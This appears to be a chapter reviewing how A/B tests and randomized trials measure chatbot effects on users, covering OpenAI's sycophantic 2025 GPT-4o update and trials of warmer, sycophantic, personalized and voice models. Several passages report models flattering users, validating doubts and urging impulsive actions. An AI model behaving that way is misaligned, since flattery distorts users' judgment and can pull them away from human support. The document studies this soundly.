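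*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says only that its A/B metrics include "usage patterns", so the claim about daily returns depends on those employees.

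The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the company would then have had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

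OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. After a hurried edit to the system prompt, it spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model.

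Neither account suggests that the randomization failed. The A/B test probably showed correctly which model users liked more, but none of its metrics could distinguish replies that users liked for being helpful from replies they liked for being flattering.

OpenAI had trained a model partly to get good thumbs ratings, and those ratings were also among the metrics used to judge it. This is much like testing a model on its own training prompts.

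The comparison model was also a problem. According to the Times, OpenAI had released GG, the version it later restored as the default, in late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. If HH was tested against GG, as seems likely, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG.

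The A/B test may have been right about what users liked, despite the backlash. The people complaining online were not a random sample, and OpenAI has not published ratings or return rates from the days after launch. Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. An average could easily hide such failures. If satisfaction rises by 1 point in 98% of conversations and falls by 20 points in the other 2%, the average still rises by about 0.6 points. A flattering model may also raise satisfaction even in the conversations where it does harm.

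OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. In an earlier statement, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people get tired of, but it won't help with a model that keeps someone satisfied for years while replacing their friends.

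OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users of GPT-5's main non-reasoning model than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paid users. OpenAI scored a random sample of replies from live traffic to get these figures, which are close to the 64% fall in its offline sycophancy score. The tests are much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but they measured the model's responses rather than whether users benefited.

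Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Lambert had written in May that leading people who train models' behavior weren't thinking about retention at all. That may be true, but OpenAI's launch decisions also depend on product managers with usage targets.

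### Why early results can mislead

Users may try a new model more because it is new. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), also from Chai Research, offers a convenient way to describe this novelty effect. It approximates engagement on day *t* as α*t*^γ, where α is the starting level and γ, normally negative, determines how quickly engagement falls. Dividing the new model's curve by the old one's gives

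$$\frac{E_{\text{new}}(t)}{E_{\text{old}}(t)} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{new}}}{\alpha_{\text{old}}}\, t^{\,\gamma_{\text{new}} - \gamma_{\text{old}}}$$

If the new model starts 20% ahead but its γ is lower by 0.06, it will be 7% ahead after a week, 2% ahead after two weeks, level at three weeks, and 8% behind by day 90. A two-week test would lead to the wrong choice for anyone who cares about the third month. Trials of warmer chatbots have found some evidence that their early appeal fades, but in the thirty-day Chai test, the retention advantage of all three versions grew over time.

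Developers can also be misled if they check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they see a significant difference. If two models are identical and the developer checks after each of ten equally large batches of data, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Stopping this way also exaggerates real effects, because the test tends to end when chance has inflated the measured effect. The developer can avoid both problems by fixing the end date in advance. To keep the option of stopping early, it can use a stricter threshold of about 1% at each of the ten checks, which brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5%.

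Another problem is interference, which occurs when one user's treatment affects another user. Suppose half of a group of users get the invented model that suggests phoning a friend, and each of them phones one other member of the group, chosen at random. Each call lowers the loneliness of both people by 1 point. Loneliness then falls by an average of 1.5 points in the new arm (1 from calls made and 0.5 from calls received) and 0.5 points in the old arm, where users only receive calls. The A/B test will therefore show a benefit of 1 point, although giving the model to everyone would produce a benefit of 2.

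Interference can also affect people outside the test. When participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial turned to friends and coworkers for help, those people also had more company, or more interruptions, and the trial measured neither. Interference more commonly occurs when one person has two accounts in different arms. That person experiences both models, which usually shrinks the difference between the arms.

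### Measuring what users learn over months

Even after the novelty has worn off, users may keep changing their behavior in response to a product. Google studied this with advertisements. People who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads, so a change that earns more clicks this week may reduce clicks for months afterwards. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running the test for longer doesn't isolate this effect. At three months, users in different arms differ both in the ads they are seeing and in what they have learned from earlier ads. The effect of learning is usually much smaller than the effect of the current ads, and seasonal changes or other updates can obscure it.

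Google solved this by continuing to measure clicks after the treatment ended. For about three months, one arm saw the new ads and the other saw the old ones. Then both arms saw identical ads, so any remaining difference in how often users clicked had to come from the ads they had seen earlier.

To track changes in clicking habits without waiting until the end of the experiment, the researchers added another group and drew new members for it every day. These people saw the new ads for only that day and had otherwise seen the old ones. On any day, the researchers could compare people who had been seeing the new ads for weeks with people seeing them for the first time. Clicking habits changed quickly at first and then settled at a new level.

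On smartphones, the learned effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years, and the researchers report that this was good for both users and the business. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that the learning was driven by the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. This finding let Google predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. These results all concern users' reactions. Google tracked browser cookies, not people, so it would have lost track of anyone who switched devices or cleared their cookies.

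A chatbot developer could copy the design by giving one arm a more flattering model for three months, then giving both arms the same model and checking whether the first arm was now quicker to reject honest criticism. Zhao and colleagues did something similar by surveying people again two weeks after the abstention ended, when everyone could use AI. Loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower in the fourteen-day arm. However, only 76% of that arm and 66% of the other answered this last survey, so the result is less reliable than the one from the trial itself.

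### Adding a user outcome to a live test

OpenAI has measured well-being separately from its A/B tests. Its *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a two-part collaboration with the MIT Media Lab. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), one part analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users, without assigning them to different conditions. The other was a randomized trial with close to 1,000 participants recruited for the study.

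Users in an A/B test bring their own problems and months of history with the model, which offline tests struggle to imitate. A large test can also include enough people in rare situations to study them. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal thoughts in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, a test with a million accounts per arm would include about 1,500 such users in each arm. The developer would have to identify them from their conversations before the test began, because the new model might change who talks about suicide.

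Getting answers from users is harder than enrolling them in an A/B test. By Lehr's formula, 1,500 people per arm are enough to detect an effect of about 0.1 SD. If only 10% of them fill in a questionnaire, the remaining 150 are enough to detect only an effect of about 0.33 SD. To detect 0.1 SD at that response rate, the developer would need 15,000 accounts per arm. The two arms together would include about 0.003% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

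## Trials of warmer and more agreeable models

Researchers can randomize a model's manner without an AI company's cooperation by changing how an existing model talks and paying people to use it. In two large trials, researchers did this and followed participants for weeks. One team varied how hard the model tried to befriend the user, and the other varied how readily it took the user's side. Both teams asked participants what they thought of the model and how their lives were going.

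### A dial for warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what they call relationship-seeking behavior. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences of its own, and gradually reveals more about itself. A model at the other extreme is cold and formal.

The researchers could have described the manner they wanted in a system prompt. Instead they used a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each word or part of a word becomes a long list of numbers, which successive layers of the model revise. At one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers replaced every list *h* with

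$$h + \lambda v$$

where *v* is the steering vector and λ sets the dose. Setting λ to 1 adds one copy of the vector and makes the model warmer, −1 subtracts one and makes it colder, and 0 leaves the model as Meta released it. To find *v*, the researchers collected nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely.

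With a dial like this, researchers can run a dose-response study, in which different arms get different amounts of the same treatment. A trial with only one warm arm and one cold arm couldn't show whether something in between would be better. Kirk and colleagues used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) and found that the model's appeal peaked at 0.5. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28. So making a typical model somewhat warmer would probably please users, but making it much warmer might not.

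Prompts gave the researchers less control than steering did. Raising λ by one unit raised a model's warmth by 2.39 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 1.83 for equivalent prompts to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Users can also persuade a prompted model to change its manner. When simulated users made requests such as "act more like a tool", the prompted models' scores moved by about 4 points and the steered model's by less than 0.25. However, the researchers ran this test at λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than the doses in the trial.

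The dial changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so a difference between the arms could come from the model's friendliness, its agreeableness or both.

### Four weeks with a warmer model

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, selected to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The main analysis compares the two warmer arms (λ above 0) with the two arms whose models were made deliberately cold (λ below 0), not with the ordinary model.

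Averaged over the month, participants rated the warmer models 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. But the lead shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session as people got bored with them, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 as people got used to them. If both trends continued linearly, the lead would disappear after a little more than six weeks. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any point (0.2 points on average, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.3).

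The effect on separation distress, by contrast, grew over the month. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week, and these ratings were 6.0 points higher in the warmer arms. The warmer models also increased people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in the future by 5.8 points.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction. They sorted participants by whether their liking and distress were rising or falling, and 23% had falling liking and rising distress. For every 23 people who got a warmer model instead of a colder one, one more person fell into this group. The researchers call that figure a "number needed to harm", which seems too strong. They classified people only by the direction of each trend, so a person whose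 feelings barely changed can count as a case. Being a little sad when something ends also isn't dependency, and much of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. 44% said goodbye, but the warmer and colder arms did not differ significantly, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

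### Why a result of zero can be informative

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warmer and colder arms (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

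If a trial with 100 people per arm found an average effect of zero, the interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.28 SD, and the warmer model could still be moderately good or bad for people. Kirk and colleagues' interval is much narrower. Their result would be unusual if the average effect of four weeks with a warmer model were outside ±0.05 SD, which is half a point when the SD is 10 points, as in the earlier example.

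About 730 people in each group finished the study, which by itself would give an interval of ±0.10 SD. The researchers halved this by adjusting for each person's score at the start. A correlation of about 0.87 between first and last scores would be enough to do that. With that precision, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.07 SD.

The result for social health is less clear, at 0.04 SD with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. It is good evidence that the warmer models did not make people much lonelier than the colder ones did, but the warmer models could have helped slightly.

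Even a precise estimate of zero effect applies only to the comparison tested. Participants in both groups used a chatbot, for a total of between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes each. Some people who rely on a companion app might exceed that in a day. Serious harm to a few people would also barely change the average. If 2% of participants had lost half a standard deviation of emotional health, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations.

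The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more than the model's warmth. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people assigned to politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something better. They compared the trial with a separate study of 1,506 people who had a single conversation and answered the questionnaires again about a month later. The people who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than this group, and those who discussed emotions had about the same. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one within the trial.

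The single-conversation study also shows that a short experiment can miss effects. The researchers assigned the model's warmth at random and, a month later, found no significant effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic model

In early 2026, another team randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each about a personal topic they chose from a list. The topics mostly involved doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could harm someone in those situations.

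All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. A system prompt made one of them sycophantic. GPT-4o tends to side with users even without such a prompt, so for the neutral chatbot the researchers had the model write a reply and then used a second call to remove any validating language. The challenging chatbot worked like the neutral one, but its conversation history included a hidden request to point out flaws in the user's reasoning.

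Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on three of the trial's four primary outcomes: how well people felt other humans understood them, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above average. The fourth was where people wanted to go for advice. Participants generally preferred close friends and family to their chatbot, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (a standardized effect, *d*, of 0.19).

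The most worrying result was lower satisfaction with real social interactions, which averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic arm and 5.70 in the neutral arm (*d* = 0.20). The time people spent with others did not differ. The researchers suggest that friends seemed less satisfying next to a chatbot that was always understanding. In the neutral arm, people felt that other humans understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic arm the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the trial did not randomize how understood people felt, and someone already disappointed in their friends may find a chatbot more understanding by comparison.

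The satisfaction result is best treated as a lead to follow up. The researchers registered it in advance, but as an exploratory measure rather than one of the trial's four main outcomes. The estimate is also imprecise. With about 340 people per arm, the interval around 0.20 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.35, and effects that only just reach significance in a trial of this size tend to be overestimates. The researchers also calculated *d* by dividing the difference by the spread of people's three-week averages. Averages vary less than single answers, so *d* is somewhat larger than it would be for a one-off survey.

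The no-chatbot arm provides no baseline for the two headline effects, because its members answered surveys only at the beginning and end of the trial, while the researchers measured social satisfaction and advice preferences weekly during it. Both effects therefore compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, and neither is evidence that any of the three chatbots was better or worse than no chatbot. The gap in satisfaction could mean that flattery made people less satisfied with their social lives, or that three weeks with a neutral chatbot made them more satisfied. This distinction matters a lot to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, though hardly to a developer choosing between two models.

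### Users preferred the model that did not help them

The same team had 500 other people talk briefly with all three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, and asked which they would most want to continue talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

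A developer would therefore rank the models differently depending on what it measured:

| Measure | Warmer vs. colder model | Sycophantic vs. neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference after a short trial | Warmer, by 11 points on engagingness | Sycophantic, which 54.6% chose from three |
| Ratings over several weeks | Warmer, but the lead shrank to 4 points | Sycophantic, which people kept finding more understanding and helpful |
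| Emotional state at the end | No difference | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Not measured separately | Neutral, by *d* = 0.20 |

If the developer relied on a preference test alone, it would release the warmer model and the sycophantic one. An outcome trial would give it no reason to prefer either the warmer or the colder model on emotional health, and some reason to prefer the neutral model to the sycophantic one. Running the preference test for longer helps only sometimes. It would have shown that the warm models were becoming less appealing, but participants' sense that the sycophantic model understood them grew over the three weeks.

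If people enjoy a warmer model more and it is equally good for them, their enjoyment is still a good reason to release it. Kirk and colleagues' participants also felt slightly better right after talking to the warmer models, by 2.5 points out of 100, though this benefit shrank over the month too.

Even within one conversation, people can also prefer a model that makes their judgment worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic model felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. They still trusted the model more and, according to the 2025 preprint, rated its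 replies about 9% higher in quality. People did not seem to notice the bias. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated both kinds of model equally objective.

Kirk and colleagues' dial changed warmth and agreement together, but Cheng and colleagues varied them independently in an experiment with written scenarios. Replies either took the user's side or did not, and sounded either warm or machine-like. Taking the user's side changed people's judgments, while tone made no significant difference. Developers who make a sycophantic model sound more neutral may therefore not reduce its effect on users' judgments.

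However, the size of these effects depends on what the sycophantic model is compared with. In the written scenarios, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with a crowd of Reddit users that the person was in the wrong, so part of the measured difference may be the effect of being criticized rather than flattered. The team behind the three-week trial compared a sycophantic chatbot with their neutral one in a single conversation about a conflict, with 1,099 people. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results don't contradict each other, because blame and willingness to apologize are different measures, but they suggest that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the non-sycophantic model's pushback.

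### How far the results carry

In both of the longer trials, participants earned money for talking to a model they had not chosen. This makes it easier to measure how a model affects people, because few of those assigned to a dull one left. But outside a trial, a user who finds a model cold can switch to another app. If a developer made its chatbot colder and its loneliest users moved to a more flattering competitor, the change could harm them even though a trial with paid participants had found it harmless.

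The researchers also decided what people talked about and for how long. Kirk and colleagues offered menus of 25 topics, and the sycophancy trial chose situations in which agreement might be harmful. The same model would presumably have less effect on someone who mostly asks for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, and might have more on someone who discusses a failing marriage with it every evening. Neither trial included months of such conversations.

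Nearly all of the outcomes are answers to questionnaires. Participants in the sycophancy trial did not know which version they had, but they could tell how agreeable it was. After three weeks with a flattering chatbot, a person may use a 7-point scale differently and rate their time with friends lower, even if that time was no worse. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intention to apologize but did not measure whether they apologized.

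The effects are also small. If satisfaction is roughly normally distributed, a *d* of 0.20 means a random person from the neutral arm would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic arm about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. No individual could detect that difference in their own life, but it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users if the effect is real and persists outside the study.

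Developers usually change a model's behavior by retraining it, which neither team did. Steering pushes every reply in the same direction, whether the user is joking or in despair. Retraining can make a model warm in small talk and firm with someone who is delusional, and a trial of steering gives little evidence about that combination. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. Llama-3.1-70B came out in July 2024, and the sycophancy trial used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results are more useful as evidence about how people respond to warmth and agreement than as evidence about any current product.

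The newest related trial, by Zhao and colleagues, compared two weeks without AI with one day without it. It left the models' manner alone, so it is not a replication, but it included a similar question about satisfaction with social interactions. Satisfaction rose by 0.14 SD more among people who gave up AI for two weeks, which narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). That fits the idea that chatbots can make people's social lives less satisfying, though this may happen for a different reason than in the three-week trial. Zhao and colleagues' participants saw more people in person when they stopped using AI. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its social interactions than the neutral group, although both spent about the same amount of time with others. Testing whether flattery has an effect of its own would require repeating the three-week trial with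 social satisfaction as the primary outcome. By Lehr's formula, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take 1,600 people per arm.

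## Trials of safety prompts, personalization, voice and tutoring limits

Besides changing how warm or agreeable a model is, developers can tell it to be careful, let it remember its users, give it a voice, or stop it from doing students' exercises for them. Researchers have tested all four changes in randomized trials. In most of these trials, the feature barely affected users' well-being. The clearest effect on a user outcome came from a trial in a high school mathematics course.

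### Testing three prompts at once

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied whether the system prompt emphasized safety, whether it asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether it included personal information about the participant. The combinations made eight arms. Participants in a ninth arm talked to the same model about hobbies.

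This is called a factorial design, and its advantage is that each participant counts in several comparisons. Each arm had about 256 people, enough by Lehr's formula to detect an effect of 0.25 SD. To measure the effect of the safety prompt, researchers can compare all four arms that had it with the four that didn't, or about 1,020 people on each side, which is enough to detect 0.125 SD. They can use the same people to measure the effects of the other two prompts. OpenAI could in principle have used such a design in 2025 to separate the effects of retraining, rerouting, hotlines and break reminders.

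However, each result is an average over the other settings. If the safety prompt helped only when the model also gave actionable advice, the main comparison would show half the benefit. To check for this, researchers must estimate the safety prompt's effect with and without actionable advice and subtract one from the other. That difference has twice the standard error of the main comparison, so detecting a difference as large as a main effect takes four times as many people.

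### People followed the advice but felt no better

About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. More than 60% said so even when the advice was high-stakes. These results would have looked impressive to a developer who measured only users' reactions.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the second survey, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Such scores usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so these differences are roughly in units of standard deviations, and both are small.

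The trial found that talking to GPT-4o about a problem was no better for people than talking to it about a hobby, but it did not compare either conversation with having no conversation. The paper's abstract describes personal advice as temporarily reducing well-being, while according to its discussion section, chatting about hobbies temporarily raised it. Either effect would produce the same gap between the groups. The hobby group also received advice, and 59.5% of its members reported following some.

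People who followed the advice did improve more than those who didn't, by 0.11 at the second survey. The advice may not be the reason, since the corresponding gap in the hobby arm was 0.17. People who found the energy to act on a suggestion may have been having a better few weeks anyway. Luettgau and colleagues randomized the prompts but not whether people followed the advice, and they warn against interpreting this result causally.

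The hobby arm also helped judge harm. In each arm, roughly 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. Without the hobby arm, a critic could have blamed the model's personal advice for all of these cases.

### A safety prompt behind a safety filter

The safety prompt made the model give slightly less advice, but it had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice or on their well-being. This trial can't show that safety prompts are pointless, because the researchers also filtered replies in every arm. A second model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counselors, screened each reply before the participant saw it. If it classified a reply as harmful, the system discarded that reply and GPT-4o generated another.

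The filter therefore also protected people without the safety prompt. The researchers had a good ethical reason for this, but they measured what a safety prompt adds when a filter is already in place. If the prompt's main benefit is preventing harmful replies, the filter removed nearly all of that benefit from the comparison.

The researchers reviewed the discarded replies and judged that 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The safety prompt didn't significantly change how often the model wrote such messages, but 22 people are too few to establish whether it has an effect. If the prompt halved the risk, about 13 people in the arms without it and 7 in the arms with it would have seen a harmful message. That difference of 6 has a standard error of about 4.5, so a trial of this size would usually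 fail to detect it.

### Models that know their users

Of the three prompts, only the one with personal information changed what people did and how they felt. It raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and raised well-being at the second survey by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). But people who got personalized advice were no better off in the end than people who had talked about hobbies.

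A single conversation may be too short for personalization to matter much. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They compared two kinds of personalization with a model that was given no information about the user. One personalized model received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the other received a profile based on a long survey that participants had filled in beforehand.

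Participants noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the model. Closeness and ratings of the model's competence and usefulness each rose at about the same rate in all three arms over the five days. Personalization also did not make people accept more of the model's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

Both personalized models did worse than the ordinary one at getting people to accept their advice on the first day (*d* = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the survey profile). The model with memory had nothing to remember yet, but it did have extra instructions on how to personalize its replies, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference. A developer testing memory should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same in both arms, or the trial may measure the effect of the wording.

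Only one of the preregistered comparisons between arms remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Compared with the control arm, people in the survey arm became more comfortable asking human experts for advice relative to asking a chatbot (*d* = 0.29). Comfort with asking friends and experts fell over the week in the control and memory arms but not in the survey arm. The researchers suggest that a model with a file on the user feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. The trial also had no arm without a chatbot, so the drop in comfort may have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

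Akbulut and colleagues analyzed only people who completed the whole study. Of the 1,107 who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the researchers removed seven more for failing both attention checks. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between arms, but different kinds of people could still have left each one. For example, the memory arm could have lost people who found the model intrusive while the control arm lost people who found it dull. With about 10% of participants missing, this kind of selective dropout could distort small differences between arms but probably not hide a large one.

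So far, there is little evidence that personalization does much to help or harm users' well-being. Akbulut and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had no effect on emotional or social health in their four-week trial. But the models in these trials all knew much less about their users than a chatbot can learn in a year.

### Voice, topic and time spent

OpenAI's interest in users' emotional attachment began with ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some outside testers who tried it in 2024 told it "I'll miss you" at the end. That interest led to OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

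Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine arms, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). The final analysis included 981 people. Each voice also had its own system prompt, so the voice condition was partly a change of personality.

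The researchers did not randomize how long people talked to the chatbot, so the findings about usage time are observational, even though they come from a randomized trial. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longest ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less social with other people. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may use a chatbot more. In their joint statement, OpenAI and MIT call these findings correlations.

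Time spent also depended on the assigned arm. People assigned to text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. In their main analysis, Fang and colleagues adjusted for this difference, in effect comparing voice and text users who had spent the same amount of time. With that adjustment, both voices looked slightly better than text, with loneliness 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a scale from 1 to 4 (about 0.05 SD) and lower emotional dependence.

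### Why adjusting for usage can undo randomization

Comparing people with equal usage can make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. Suppose a trial assigns 200 people to a text chatbot and 200 to a voice chatbot, and neither chatbot affects loneliness. In each arm, half the people have a bad month, because of a breakup or a lost job, and finish with a loneliness score of 3. The other half finish with a score of 2.

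People having a bad month chat more, and so do people in the voice arm. In the text arm, 50% of people having a bad month become heavy users, compared with 10% of the rest. In the voice arm, 90% of people having a bad month become heavy users, compared with 50% of the rest.

| | Text arm | Voice arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 with a bad month, 10 without: average 2.83 | 90 with, 50 without: average 2.64 |
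| Light users | 50 with, 90 without: average 2.36 | 10 with, 50 without: average 2.17 |
| Everyone | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Participants in the two arms are equally lonely overall, as they should be. But among both heavy and light users, those in the voice arm are less lonely by 0.19 points. Adjusting for usage would therefore make voice appear to reduce loneliness.

Being a heavy user means something different in each arm. Most people become heavy users of text only if something is wrong, while many become heavy users of voice just because they enjoy it. Random assignment made the two arms alike, but sorting people by something they did afterwards made the groups different again.

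Researchers can safely adjust for characteristics they measured before assignment, as Fang and colleagues did for initial loneliness. That would not help in the example, because the bad month came after those measurements. Usage is also hard to compare because Fang and colleagues had to estimate text users' time from rules of thumb, and five minutes of text may not be the same amount of use as five minutes of voice.

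Even without this bias, the adjusted figure may be the wrong one for a developer deciding whether to offer voice, who needs to know its total effect, including the effect of any extra use. Suppose voice lowers loneliness by 0.04 points for the same amount of use, but the extra time it encourages raises loneliness by 0.05. Giving people voice would then make them 0.01 points lonelier, while the adjusted analysis would show a benefit.

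The simplest solution is to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, charts the average changes in each arm without adjusting for usage, but it bases its conclusions about voice on the adjusted analysis. The unadjusted chart also covers only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who met the study's conditions. Among other exclusions, the researchers removed people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row or did not keep to their assigned mode. Because this behavior came after assignment, excluding people for it can bias the comparison in the same way as adjusting for usage.

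The bias in the invented example is much larger than the differences Fang and colleagues reported, and nobody can tell from the published results how biased their trial was. The safest reading is that the voices neither raised nor lowered loneliness much over four weeks.

The trial can't show whether ChatGPT was good or bad for people, because participants in every arm used it. Across all arms, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

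### How OpenAI used the findings

The findings about heavy users gave some of OpenAI's safety researchers the idea that ChatGPT could suggest a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI dropped the idea, then took it up months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

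The proposal relied on a finding from a part of the trial that wasn't randomized, so the skeptics were right to question its rigor. But that was a reason to test the reminder rather than drop it. OpenAI could have shown reminders to a random half of its heavy users and surveyed both halves about loneliness a month later. This would have measured the reminder's effect directly and helped to show whether long sessions cause harm. If the reminders shortened sessions and users became less lonely, the skeptics would have had much better evidence than any correlation between usage and loneliness. A reminder is also easy to add and withdraw, so the company didn't need strong evidence before trying one.

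### Tutors that withhold answers

Learning is easier to measure than loneliness, because researchers can take the chatbot away and give students an exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without help.

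The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three arms for the practice period. One arm had only textbooks and notes. Another had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, much like ChatGPT. The third had the same model with tutoring limits. Its prompt contained the correct solution, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

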